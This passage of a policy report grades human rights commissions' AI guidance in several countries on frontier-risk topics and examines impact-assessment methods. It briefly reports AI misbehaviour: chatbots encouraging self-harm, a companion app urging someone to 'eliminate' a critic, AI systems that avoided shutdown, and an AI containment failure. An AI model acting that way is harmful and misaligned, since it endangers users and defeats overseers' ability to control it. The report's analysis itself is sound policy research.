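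Chatbots were the exception because the commission was concerned with the model's own output. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old had obtained advice from Snapchat's chatbot about having sex for the first time with a 31-year-old. Other chatbots had encouraged people to harm themselves. The commission recommended robust safeguards, specific regulation against harmful responses, and intense testing of those safeguards "with different interactions over a prolonged period". These recommendations earn the top grade, "recommends", on general-purpose models.

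Developers use similar methods to test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and a regulator could read "harmful responses" broadly enough to include such help. Nothing suggests that the commission meant it that way. Its examples are mostly of vulnerable users whom a chatbot might hurt or exploit, and its recommendations are about consumer products and protecting their users.

The submission is harder to grade on catastrophic misuse. The commission feared that deepfakes could distort high-stakes decisions in a military or international crisis, when there is little time to check for fakes. Somebody might fabricate images of soldiers committing war crimes to justify a violent response, or incite violence against a marginalised group. This describes how people could use AI to cause mass harm, so it only just meets the standard for "analyses". It takes up one paragraph, and the recommendations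 that follow (detection technology, public education and a review of the law) are about deepfakes in general. The discussion of AI's risks does not cover biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

Loss of control is absent from that discussion too. The closest example is an anecdote about Replika, a companion app, which told an Italian journalist to "eliminate" someone who hated artificial intelligence. The commission cited it as an example of abusive behaviour by a product that might exploit teenagers and people with mental illness. A writer on AI safety might have asked why a model would give such advice and what would happen if a more capable one could act on it.

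The commission's pages on neurotechnology make it hard to believe that it avoided frontier risk because the subject was speculative. They describe experiments in which researchers used brain implants to make mice eat and to give them false memories, then ask whether someone could improve the technology until it manipulated human thoughts and actions. The commission discussed "mind control" and suggested that the international community might have to rethink modern human rights. By November 2023 it was also preparing a background report on neurotechnology. It was therefore willing to speculate, at least where a future technology threatened something that an individual recognisably has, such as a private mind, and that a treaty already protected.

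Domestic events also drew the Human Rights Commission's attention back to decisions about individuals. A royal commission had just reported on Robodebt, a scheme that began in 2015. An algorithm compared the income people had declared to the tax office with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and automatically sent debt notices to those whose figures differed. Many of the notices were wrong. The royal commission heard from Kathleen Madgwick, whose son took his own life hours after learning of a supposed debt of $2,000. Robodebt used crude automation rather than advanced AI, but it gave the Human Rights Commission much better evidence of harm than any forecast.

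The submission restates the 2021 proposals on notice, reasons, review and an audit of government systems, several almost word for word. It again proposes an AI Safety Commissioner with the same four functions. The commission added that existing regulators would need more money in the meantime, and that the office should draw on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights when advising companies.

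Two months later, a UN advisory body asked for papers on the global governance of AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Centring Human Rights in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a shorter version of the July submission. It covers privacy, neurotechnology, automation bias and algorithmic bias, but omits the earlier discussion of chatbots. The commission urged the UN body to anchor its work in human rights, produce guidance and emphasise national regulation over self-regulation by companies. National regulation would suit a case like Robodebt, but it is less helpful for a country whose people mostly use models built in the United States or China. The submission addresses none of the three questions by which this subject can be graded, although global governance was the topic on which cross-border dangers would have been easiest to raise.

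In May 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission made a submission to a parliamentary committee on adopting AI. The commission's summary of it, *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), lists algorithmic bias, automation bias, disinformation and the environmental impact of training models. The six recommendations ranged from centring human rights in regulation to establishing a national AI Commissioner. The summary does not mention frontier risk, but the full submission might, so it is safer to grade only the summary.

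The commission called its proposed office the "AI Safety Commissioner" in 2021 and in July 2023, and the "AI Commissioner" from September 2023 onwards. It gave no reason for the change, and the later name may only be shorthand.

### Autonomous weapons

Between these submissions, the Australian Human Rights Commission wrote several times about lethal autonomous weapons. It sent *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) to a committee that advises the UN Human Rights Council. The following February, it raised the subject with the Australian Parliament in *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024).

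The Australian Human Rights Commission defined autonomous weapons as ones that independently select and attack targets, and acknowledged that most existing ones were not fully autonomous because a person usually still intervened, if only to activate them. It cited a reported attack on retreating soldiers in Libya by "fire, forget and find" weapons. The Commission wanted specific regulation urgently because the weapons would be harder to regulate once they were widely available. In an earlier speech, which it summarised for the UN committee, it had also raised domestic terrorism and arms races. It was one of the two main drafters of a joint submission in which the NHRI Digital Rights Alliance, a group of human rights institutions, called for a ban on some autonomous weapons.

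These texts fall outside the grading scale, but they make some explanations of the commission's silence elsewhere less plausible. The commission was willing to write about large-scale death, machines that act without human direction, and the need to act before a technology spreads. Much of the reasoning would also apply to frontier AI. For example, the argument that autonomous weapons will be harder to control once they are widely available could also be made about a dangerous model that anyone can download.

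The commission may have treated the two subjects differently because of how they reached it. Autonomous weapons had already been the subject of a decade of diplomatic talks and an international campaign, there was a body of law on armed conflict to draw on, and both submissions responded to committees examining military matters. Frontier risk had no comparable tradition in human rights law in 2023. If so, the commission would address frontier models once asked about them.

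### October 2024

On 5 September 2024 the industry department published a proposals paper on "mandatory guardrails", binding rules for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Its questions for respondents also covered general-purpose models. The Australian Human Rights Commission replied on 4 October with *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), which contains eight recommendations and does not mention general-purpose models.

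The commission responded in detail to other parts of the paper. The department had presented a choice between defining high-risk AI by general principles and listing high-risk uses, and the commission wanted both. It said the list should include hiring, promotion and dismissal, because a rejected applicant who can't find out how a system works may face an impossible burden of proof. It also wanted an Australian AI Act, a timetable for introducing it, and a rule that organisations explain their systems in terms people can understand.

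It also asked for a category of prohibited uses and suggested three: facial recognition, for which it renewed its call for a moratorium; sexual deepfakes, which Parliament had recently made a crime; and social scoring, in which a government or company rates people on their personal, financial and political conduct. The commission described social scoring as a potential danger and cited China as a precedent. It did not mention help with biological weapons here, although a category of banned uses would have been an obvious place to do so.

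The commission was equally selective in its use of European law. It cited the EU's AI Act as the most notable comparable regime and borrowed from the Act's list of prohibited practices, but its submission did not address the Act's rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm.

The commission was asked an open question about risks in 2023 and a more pointed one in 2024, but it wrote less about general-purpose models the second time. It did not even repeat its own recommendations on testing chatbots, which the proposed guardrails could have accommodated. The omission shows that an invitation to comment was not enough. However, the commission had only 29 days to respond, its submission was a few pages long, and respondents could choose which questions to answer. The omission therefore does not show that anyone at the commission considered general-purpose models harmless,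 or even that they had discussed the matter and decided to leave it out.

The documents better fit a more mundane explanation, that the commission reused positions it had already researched and agreed, as a small institution with a month to respond naturally would. Nine of the submission's 25 endnotes cite the commission's own 2021 report or its July 2023 submission. The commission had formed most of its positions in an inquiry that left out general-purpose models, and the inquiry's scope continued to shape its work after the reasons for that scope no longer held. In 2021 the commission could fairly call more general AI speculative, but by 2024 a large part of the public was using general-purpose chatbots.

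The commission also had reason to repeat its earlier advice. It told the department that the government had not implemented most of the 38 recommendations, and that reform was failing to keep up with the technology. If the government has yet to guarantee people an explanation of automated decisions, asking for that again may seem more useful than raising a new subject on which the commission has no particular expertise.

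The commission did change its position on one point. In 2021 it had argued that Australia did not need a dedicated AI regulator, but it now welcomed the department's proposal for one to monitor and enforce the guardrails. Its only objection was that the role was too narrow, because it wanted its AI Commissioner to educate the public and support other regulators as well. It included enforcement in the office's possible role, which brings the proposal closer to a body that could stop a company from doing something, although the commission did not suggest that the office should approve models before release.

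### The government's 2026 framework

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national AI framework, with Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in his department. Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay responded the next day in *Government’s artificial intelligence regulation needs human rights at the centre*. She welcomed the plan but thought the discussion focused too much on economic growth and strategic advantage, and wanted human rights to be a central and explicit part of it.

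Finlay's examples would have fit in the 2021 report. She wrote that AI can affect whether someone gets a job interview, receives a service or is flagged as a risk. These are all decisions about individuals. She also named inequality, misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. The article does not mention general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, although the UN panel's findings on AI systems that avoided shutdown came out in the same month. Newspaper columns are short and written for a general audience, so this omission is weaker evidence than the October 2024 submission.

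Finlay's column asked for human rights safeguards within the government's plan, but it did not compare the new office with the one the commission had been proposing for five years. In 2021 the commission recommended a statutory body, independent of government in its structure and operations. An office in the prime minister's department is not such a body, whatever expertise it acquires.

The table grades these documents on the three questions. It leaves out the submissions on autonomous weapons.

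| Document | General-purpose models | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report, March 2021 | Mentions artificial general intelligence, to set it aside | Silent in the summary and recommendations | Silent in the summary and recommendations |
| Submission on responsible AI, July 2023 | Recommends safeguards, testing and regulation for chatbots | Analyses deepfakes in a military crisis, in one paragraph | Silent in the discussion of risks |
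| Submission to the UN advisory body, September 2023 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Summary of the submission on adopting AI, May 2024 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Submission on mandatory guardrails, October 2024 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Finlay's article, July 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

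## What the guidance of other national institutions covers and omits

South Korea's human rights commission has come closer than most to addressing frontier risk. In December 2025 it asked the government to apply safety duties to general-purpose models that a draft decree would have left out. Institutions in France, Britain, the Philippines and Morocco have written mainly about the same issues as the Australian inquiry, such as bias, privacy and decisions about individuals. Taiwan's commission also raised deepfakes and the electricity that large models consume.

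### Six bodies, graded

Two of the documents in the table below are opinions on AI in general. France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH, unanimously adopted its *Avis relatif à l’impact de l’intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022) seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission addressed the other opinion to its government in December 2025. Its title, *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書* (2025), means roughly "an opinion on human rights governance for AI development in Taiwan". GANHRI has not accredited the Taiwanese commission, and Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, but the commission does much the same work as an accredited one.

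Two more commissions responded to proposed laws. The Philippine Commission on Human Rights summarised its views on a set of AI bills in its *Position Paper on House Bills* and in a press statement, *CHR issues position paper on promoting human rights-based approaches*. A group of Korean unions and civil society organisations set out the South Korean commission's opinion point by point in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations* (2025).

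The last two are short. *Millions may be digital natives, but how many is AI leaving behind?* is an article by Marcial Boo, then chief executive of Britain's EHRC. The other is an announcement by Morocco's National Human Rights Council (CNDH) that GANHRI would devote its 2026 annual meeting to AI and digital spaces.

| Body | Document and date | Text graded | Main subjects | General-purpose models | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
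|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNCDH, France | Opinion, April 2022 | Summary and introduction | Social scoring, biometric identification, human intervention in decisions | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| EHRC, Britain | Article by Boo, undated | Full text | Biased recruitment, digital exclusion | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Commission on Human Rights, Philippines | Position paper on AI bills, 2025 | The commission's two summaries | Privacy, discrimination, jobs, gender, oversight | Silent | Silent | Silent |
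| CNDH, Morocco | Notice before GANHRI's 2026 meeting | Full text | Privacy, expression, health, education, children | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| National Human Rights Commission, Taiwan | Opinion, December 2025 | Full text | Discrimination, privacy, disinformation, deepfakes, governance, jobs and energy | Recommends disclosure of large models' energy use | Silent | Silent |
| National Human Rights Commission of Korea | Opinion on a draft AI decree, December 2025 | Civil society groups' summary | High-impact AI, affected people, security exemptions, safety duties | Recommends wider safety duties | Silent | Silent |

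The third column shows which grades are based on summaries. A topic's absence from a summary is weaker evidence that the guidance omits it than its absence from the full text. The French and Taiwanese grades are based on texts in the original languages, and the Korean grades on an English text.

Six bodies are also a small sample. The table does not cover the institutions of the Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Canada, New Zealand, India, Kenya or South Africa, any of which may have written about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

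### AI as an aid to decisions

The CNCDH took up AI on its own initiative and began by objecting to the name. It argued that terms such as "artificial intelligence", "neural networks" and "deep learning" make software sound human, which leads some people to resist it and others to trust it too much. It saw the technology as above all mathematics. Its first recommendation was that public institutions use a more neutral term, such as "algorithmic decision-support systems". It kept "AI" for the rest of the opinion because the term was established.

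The suggested term fits software that ranks benefit claimants, and it makes clear that the official using the software still makes the decision. Neither it nor the Australian commission's "AI-informed decision" of a year earlier fits a chatbot that writes computer code or an agent that carries out a long task alone. The two institutions have different founding laws but divided up the subject in nearly the same way.

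The CNCDH recognised that some AI is hard to understand. It explained that in machine learning, programmers write a learning procedure and supply data, and the computer infers its own rules. In extreme cases, even the designers cannot tell how the system reaches its results. Researchers who worry about loss of control often start from the same fact, because it makes a system's behaviour hard to predict. The CNCDH was concerned instead with the difficulty of giving people information about a system that affects them.

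The CNCDH also thought existing law was too narrow. Many systems use data that do not identify anyone, so data protection law may not apply to them. Others sort people into groups that no discrimination law protects. One such group, an example the CNCDH took from the French data protection authority (CNIL), is dog owners in the Paris region aged 35 to 40 who do sport at least twice a week. An insurer could charge them a different price for health cover. The CNCDH wanted binding rules that would reach beyond data protection and discrimination law, but its examples still involved people whom a system had sorted or judged.

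The bans proposed in a press release from the CNCDH (2022) had the same focus: social scoring, remote biometric identification in places open to the public, and emotion recognition. The commission also wanted more thought before courts used AI. For permitted systems, it called for prior impact studies and supervision throughout the system's life. People subject to a decision involving an algorithm would have a right to human intervention and some say over the criteria the system applied.

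Timing partly explains this omission. The CNCDH was commenting on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. But its demands had changed little a year after ChatGPT's release. In November 2023, according to *Défenseur des droits et intelligence artificielle*, the CNCDH and France's Defender of Rights called for bans on biometric systems and predictive policing, and for rights of appeal, as part of a joint European declaration.

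Extreme risks were more prominent in the British debate about AI. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, including one on safety, security and robustness. Carter, in *EHRC*, recalls that it came out while an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development was gaining support from technology leaders. The EHRC replied in June with a 23-page response. Its chair, Kishwer Falkner, warned of "the risks posed by unchecked AI advancement", but the oversight she described was meant to keep AI from worsening existing biases or causing new discrimination.

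In *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns* (2023), the EHRC also asked for a greater focus on human rights and equality and for significantly more funding for regulators like itself. When the government later updated its plans, the commission again objected that the five principles paid too little attention to equality and human rights, according to Whittaker's *Regulating AI*, a law firm's note. These accounts establish the commission's main message, but they are too short to show whether its full 23-page response discussed frontier models, so the response has no grade in the table.

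Boo gave an example of what the EHRC had in mind. Recruitment software trained mostly on men's CVs may discriminate against women, who might then never see adverts for engineering jobs. He wrote that most employers do not intend this, but that they need to check their systems or risk claims under the Equality Act 2010. Employers can follow this advice, and a tribunal can enforce it.

Liam Herrick, chief commissioner of Ireland's commission, made a broader political argument. He told a parliamentary committee on AI that the country's approach must be based on human rights and equality, not only on competitiveness and innovation (IHREC's *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*). He and Falkner were both addressing governments that wanted growth from AI, as Finlay was in Australia in 2026. An institution addressing such a government may have to use most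 of a short hearing or press release to argue that human rights belong in the policy at all.

### The scandals behind the guidance

European institutions learned about automated systems partly from cases in which public authorities had done serious harm with them. In the best-known case, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over several years, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. It made many of them repay the whole benefit, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros.

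The Dutch tax authority used a model that gave each application a risk score, which helped officials choose whom to check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

At the end of that year, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for judging when risk profiles discriminate by race or nationality. The institute is also the country's equality body, so discrimination was the part of the affair it had the clearest mandate to address. Discrimination law already covered what had happened, and thousands of parents had letters showing what the authority had demanded of them. The remaining task was to explain how the law applied to a risk score, in terms officials could use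 before building another.

French guidance did not depend on a scandal of that size. In 2017 the Defender of Rights, an ombudsman who also serves as the country's equality body, warned that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud singled out certain categories of people for checks. Because the Defender deals with social security, it is well placed to notice such problems early. In *Algorithmes et discriminations* (2020), the Defender and the CNIL widened the warning to algorithms in social benefits, policing, justice and recruitment. They also observed that the pandemic had increased the use of digital tools while many people remained unaware of how they worked.

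Britain's EHRC compared AI with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, many of them based on its figures. Horizon was not AI, but the EHRC warned that AI systems now in use were "many times more powerful and complex than the Horizon system", as Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond* reported. The EHRC concluded that AI needed strong and properly funded regulation.

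The EHRC based its argument here on how powerful AI systems had become, which is rare in rights bodies' writing on AI. Most of these bodies focus on where a system is used and whom it affects. Even so, the Horizon comparison is about an institution that trusted faulty software and ruined innocent people. It is less useful for understanding the risk from a model that does exactly what its user wants when that user is planning to attack a power station.

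The Robodebt scheme played a similar part in Australia. None of these scandals required a frontier model, and the victims of each needed someone to explain the result, correct it and compensate them. Guidance written afterwards therefore focuses on whether an organisation could do those things. Frontier risk has not yet produced a comparable event. The containment failure at OpenAI in September 2026 interrupted the company's own training but did not leave thousands of people with wrongful debts.

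### What changed after chatbots

Taiwan's commission wrote its opinion three years after ChatGPT appeared, and the opinion opens with the rise of generative AI in 2022. Two of its six main chapters, on disinformation and sexual deepfakes, are largely about content that generative AI produces.

The chapter on disinformation draws on the 2024 presidential election. The Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau told the commission that people had used deepfakes to manipulate the election, and that it had opened nine cases on disinformation and one on foreign interference. Taiwan AI Labs, a research group, found large numbers of coordinated accounts that used AI to mass-produce audio, video and text. About half disappeared after the vote. The commission asked the government to hold social media platforms responsible for what they spread and to teach people, especially children, to judge sources.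 This political harm is serious but falls below the threshold for catastrophic misuse.

Civil society groups told the commission that school pupils were making fake nude pictures of classmates, sometimes with apps that "undress" a person in one click. The commission also cited a US child protection centre that had received more than 7,000 reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI in two years. Taiwan recorded 4,486 reports of child sexual exploitation in 2024, but its statistics did not show how many involved AI. The commission therefore recommended a separate category for generative AI in the statistics, to provide evidence for future laws.

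The opinion also discussed the data that companies use to build and run general-purpose models. The commission recommended that companies get people's consent before training on their data. It reported complaints that outsiders could not tell whether a project that the health ministry and Google began in 2024 used national health insurance records. It also noted that many Indigenous languages have been passed down by speech, so there is little text to train models on, and proposed collections of training material that Indigenous peoples would help govern.

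The recommendation that refers most directly to large models is about electricity use. The commission wanted the government to create a regulatory system that would make the energy consumption of "large or energy-intensive" models more transparent. The economics ministry expected AI's power demand in Taiwan to rise from about 0.24 gigawatts in 2023 to 2.28 gigawatts in 2027. The recommendation earns the top grade on general-purpose models, though a reader who saw only the grade would probably not expect it to be about energy. Energy figures might give a regulator a rough idea of which models were largest, but they wouldn't show whether any of them could help someone make a pathogen.

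Chatbots led institutions to add harms from content, training data and energy use to their guidance, alongside the harms from decisions that it already covered. Deepfakes had come up earlier. Park reported in Asia Economy that South Korea's commission raised deepfake pornography in 2020, when it commented on a bill to promote the AI industry.

The Taiwanese commission's choice of legal material helps to explain what it left out. It first decided that AI might affect equality, privacy, freedom of thought and expression, work, education and culture. It then went through the main human rights treaties and listed the articles that protect those rights. It took eight articles from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but not Article 6, which protects the right to life. It also left out Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on life, liberty and security of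 person. Because the commission built its six chapters around the rights it had chosen, its analysis began without the right to life, the most natural basis for an argument about mass harm.

The opinion from Taiwan's commission summarises a UN human rights office list of the rights that generative AI may affect, which begins with freedom from physical and psychological harm. It also reports the UN office's view that states should prohibit AI systems if nobody can adequately reduce the risks they pose to human rights. A commission could apply that principle to a model that gives effective help with biological weapons, but Taiwan's did not. Its own recommendations on high-risk AI concern matters such as impact assessment, complaints and compensation.

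The commission was also selective about foreign laws. It recommended learning from the EU's AI Act and described the Act's risk categories, supervision by national authorities and controlled testing environments. It praised South Korea's AI law for its clear division of responsibilities and its duties on companies. But it did not discuss the EU Act's rules for general-purpose models, or the South Korean provision that bases safety duties on how much computing a developer uses in training. The Australian commission had been similarly selective about the EU's Act a year earlier.

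Morocco's CNDH listed similar rights in its notice about GANHRI: privacy, data protection, expression, non-discrimination, access to information, participation, health, education and children's rights. Amina Bouayach, who chairs both the CNDH and GANHRI, said that human rights institutions should contribute to the governance of AI "from their design to their training". That could include the development of frontier models, before anyone uses them, but the short notice does not explain what this would involve.

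### South Korea's computing threshold

South Korea's commission followed a fairly typical course before 2025. Cho's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines* reports that in May 2022 the commission issued guidelines on developing and using AI, and recommended that the prime minister and the relevant ministers apply them. The Taiwanese commission summarises the guidelines' principles as human dignity, explanation, privacy and self-determination, non-discrimination, impact assessment and rules graded by risk.

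South Korea's parliament passed the AI Framework Act in late 2024, to take effect on 22 January 2026. A group of ruling-party lawmakers wanted to suspend for three years the duties it places on companies. On 1 September 2025 the country's human rights commission announced that it had asked the speaker of parliament to consider the suspension carefully, because the duties were needed to make AI transparent, safe and reliable from the planning stage onwards (MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025)). The commission was defending safety duties as part of its human rights work, but it did not mention any extreme risk.

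In November the science ministry published a draft decree with the details. The Act requires companies to identify and reduce risks, and to monitor for accidents, when they have trained an AI system with more than a certain amount of computing, which the decree would set. The ministry proposed 10²⁶ operations, meaning the total number of calculations used to train the model. The commission wanted the duties to apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that amount, which would bring in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵, for example.

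Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before testing the model, and because more training has generally produced more capable models. It is only a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computing, and a model below the threshold may still be good at one dangerous task.

According to *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, the commission objected to the ministry's threshold of 10²⁶ because nothing in South Korea had yet reached it. A safety duty that applied to no domestic model would have been little use to a regulator. Lowering the threshold would cover smaller models, including any Korean ones above 10²⁵, but would make no difference to a foreign model already above 10²⁶. The commission was therefore trying to extend safety duties to more developers,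 not to make them stricter for the most capable models.

The civil society groups' summary also does not connect the lower threshold with a particular harm. A company that took the duties seriously might test whether its model helped people to make biological weapons, or whether it resisted being shut down. Because the summary mentions neither danger, the opinion receives "recommends" for general-purpose models and "silent" for these two dangers.

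The commission based its opinion on human dignity, which it wanted the decree to protect throughout the development and use of AI. Its founding law, the *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act* (2001), includes the recognition of human dignity among its purposes. Human dignity is a wider basis than discrimination law because it does not require a victim with a protected characteristic and allows the commission to comment on a model before release.

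Another of the eight recommendations, on defence and national security, also refers to the right to life. The draft decree let the intelligence chief, the defence minister and the head of the national police decide which AI systems were solely for those purposes and so exempt from the Act. The commission thought this gave them too much discretion in an area where AI might violate the right to life. It asked the government to narrow the exemption and have the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee deliberate on it.

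The South Korean and Australian commissions both discussed loss of life when writing about military or security AI. The other five texts in the table do not discuss military AI. Even the Taiwanese commission, which devoted several paragraphs to foreign interference in elections, did not mention autonomous weapons.

The rest of the South Korean opinion is closer to other institutions' work than its technical correction on the computing threshold is. The commission wanted emotion recognition in schools and workplaces to count as high-impact AI, and asked for protections for people such as job applicants, patients and borrowers. It also wanted companies to keep records for ten years instead of five, and human rights experts to sit on the strategy committee alongside engineers and industry representatives.

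The commission most likely raised it because the draft decree contained a number it could object to. It routinely comments on legislation, having issued 697 opinions between 2001 and 2022, and it went through this decree almost provision by provision. It issued its opinion on 21 December, a day before the public consultation ended, so it had little time to persuade the ministry. The civil society groups doubted that the ministry was willing to take much notice.

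### The Philippine bills

National institutions do not always comment on capability thresholds in draft laws. Most of the AI bills filed in the Philippine House of Representatives borrowed the EU's approach to general-purpose models, including capability thresholds such as 10²⁵ operations, according to the Inquirer opinion article *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*. The Philippine commission reviewed a group of House AI bills in a position paper that had appeared by October 2025. Neither of the paper's two summaries mentions general-purpose models or a threshold.

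The Philippine Commission on Human Rights recommended a single comprehensive law, which it called a Magna Carta for Responsible AI. It wanted human rights impact assessments before AI systems are used, continuous work to reduce bias, an independent oversight body and a register of AI systems. It relied on the 1987 constitution, the country's data privacy and cybercrime laws, and international human rights treaties, including the right to work in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. As the country's "Gender Ombud", it also called for measures against gender bias in recruitment. *CHR* (Ong Ki, 2025), the Manila Bulletin's report on the statement, led with workers' rights.

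Some of these proposals could apply to frontier models with little change. An oversight body with a register would know which models companies were offering in the country, and lawmakers could later give it the power to demand safety tests. The commission's summaries do not suggest that it intended this use. The full position paper may examine the individual bills more closely, including their thresholds.

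The opinion article in the Inquirer offers a reason why a commission might choose not to address such provisions. It argues that the EU has the market power and institutions to supervise how companies develop frontier models, whereas the Philippines may be unable to enforce its law against developers abroad, in which case the bills would create obligations with no practical effect. On this view, a country that imports its AI should concentrate on the organisations that use it, as human rights institutions usually do already.

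That argument is stronger for the Philippines than for South Korea, where domestic companies train large models and a regulator can reach them. Even in the Philippines, it is not decisive. A government that cannot inspect a foreign developer might still refuse to buy its models, or ask for the results of tests done elsewhere. A human rights commission could recommend either without technical staff.

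### Safety as another body's job

Some governments have assigned work on advanced AI to specialist bodies, so human rights institutions may see it as another body's responsibility. Canada announced an AI Safety Institute in 2024, with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. On 23 February 2026, Samir Chhabra, an official from the industry department, described the institute's work to a Senate committee that was beginning a study of AI, human rights and economic security (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Evidence* (2026)).

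Chhabra began with bias, telling the senators that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination "regardless of the technological means used" and that federal departments had been subject to a directive on automated decisions since 2020. As an example of the safety institute's work, he cited funding for safer and more equitable models for linguistic minorities. He then listed three National Research Council projects as work on bias. One evaluated frontier models in several languages, and another examined how developers can accidentally remove a model's safeguards when they adapt it.

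The project on safeguards also matters for catastrophic misuse, because developers can lose safeguards against helping with weapons in the same way. Chhabra did not mention this in his opening statement. The committee had asked about vulnerable groups and the right to work, and he chose the parts of the government's safety research that seemed to answer that question.

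## How human rights impact assessments treat rare and extreme harms

Rights bodies in Australia, France, the Philippines and South Korea have all asked for some form of human rights impact assessment of AI, a structured review of how a system may affect people's rights, ideally done before anyone uses it. These bodies' strongest powers over AI come from discrimination law, but an assessment can cover any right, including the right to life. That makes it the most promising of their usual methods for dealing with frontier risk. The UN's rule for prioritising harms gives priority to rare catastrophes, but most assessment procedures give nobody a reason to list such a catastrophe in the first place.

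### The steps

*When AI governs, who guards our rights?* (2026), a UN Development Programme article, describes a school that was considering using AI to profile its students. The assessors first described the system and its setting. The system would use grades, behaviour and learning styles, as well as health data for students with disabilities. The assessors then identified the people affected and six fundamental rights at stake, including human dignity, non-discrimination and education. Next, they considered how harm could arise. An inaccurate profile might mark a child as less capable, or amplify bias about disability or family background. At this stage, assessors usually rate the severity and likelihood of each harm.

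The next step is mitigation, which means changing the system or its use to make a harm less likely or less serious. The school considered some changes, decided that the potential harm still outweighed the benefits, and dropped the system. If it had gone ahead, it would also have needed a remedy, such as a way for parents to challenge a profile, and a plan to review the assessment while the system was in use.

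An assessment can therefore conclude that a system should not be used. *10 key recommendations for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (April 2025), from the European network ENNHRI, cites an assessment in Rotterdam which concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system, because of doubts about its transparency and legality. This matters for frontier risk, where the main decision is often whether to release a model at all.

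### The UN's test of severity

The United Nations set out the method for companies in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). The Principles are not legally binding, but they apply to companies of every size in every country. A company should look for harms that it may cause or contribute to, and those linked to its products through its business relationships.

Severity depends on a harm's scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects), and whether anyone can restore those people to a position at least as good as the one they were in before. The United Nations explains in an interpretive guide to the Principles that any one of the three can be enough to make a harm severe, and that money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore people's position. Deaths in an epidemic cannot be undone, whereas an employer can reconsider an applicant it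 wrongly rejected.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its harms at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. For human rights, the United Nations guide states that low probability "alone cannot justify reducing the priority" of a severe harm, whereas ordinary risk management would give probability about as much weight as severity. The guide gives harm to life and health as an example where severity may be self-evident.

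This rule is about as favourable to addressing frontier risk as a general rule could be, but it has limits. It sets the order in which a company addresses harms, not how much effort each one gets, so a company that starts with the gravest harm must still deal with the others. The company also judges severity relative to the other harms it has identified, so it cannot prioritise help with biological weapons if it never listed that harm.

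A sceptic could also object that the rule sets no minimum probability. Read literally, it would put an almost impossible disaster ahead of every ordinary injustice, and a company could use that as an excuse to neglect its job applicants. The guide partly answers this by defining due diligence as what a reasonable and prudent company would do. That definition excludes fanciful risks, but it doesn't settle whether a 1 in 10,000 chance should count.

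ENNHRI adopted the UN's test in its 2025 statement and wrote in a footnote that companies should prioritise a very severe risk even if it is unlikely. It did not connect this to AI-enabled weapons or any other extreme danger.

Not every method built on the Guiding Principles keeps their rule about probability. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation from the EU, for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes the three parts of severity from the UN but gives probability more influence. After an initial analysis, assessors may skip the remaining steps if the effects they have found are "insignificant or unlikely". This is meant to spare low-risk systems and makes sense for a spam filter, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death is also unlikely. The guidance also allows a fuller response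 to serious potential harms, so a careful assessor could continue, but one who wanted to stop could cite the word "unlikely" as justification.

ENNHRI recommended parts of HUDERIA to the European Commission and wanted the EU's method to follow the Guiding Principles. It did not comment on how HUDERIA and the Guiding Principles differ on unlikely harms.

### Who has to assess, and when

The Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national institution, has written guidance for companies that make technology as well as for those that use it. It first published its guidance on assessing digital business activities in 2020, according to its *Key principles for human rights impact assessment of digital business activities*. *Guide helps companies respect human rights in an increasingly digitalised world*, also from the institute, gives as one example of harm a company that sells facial recognition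 in countries without data protection laws. Such a seller has reason to assess the product, whatever the buyer does. A developer of general-purpose models could use the same guidance but is not obliged to.

Other national institutions have written for narrower audiences. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Artificial intelligence in banking* (2023), developed with National Australia Bank, is a tool for banks that are building AI into their decisions, and continues the commission's earlier work on AI-informed decisions. In Canada, the Ontario Human Rights Commission produced a tool with the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, and with help from the federal human rights commission. The Law Commission's *LCO and OHRC release Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* lists AI developers, managers and owners among the tool's intended users. They are meant to use it throughout a system's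 life, but to look for discrimination. A tool written for developers can therefore still leave out frontier risk if its questions concern only unequal treatment.

#### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

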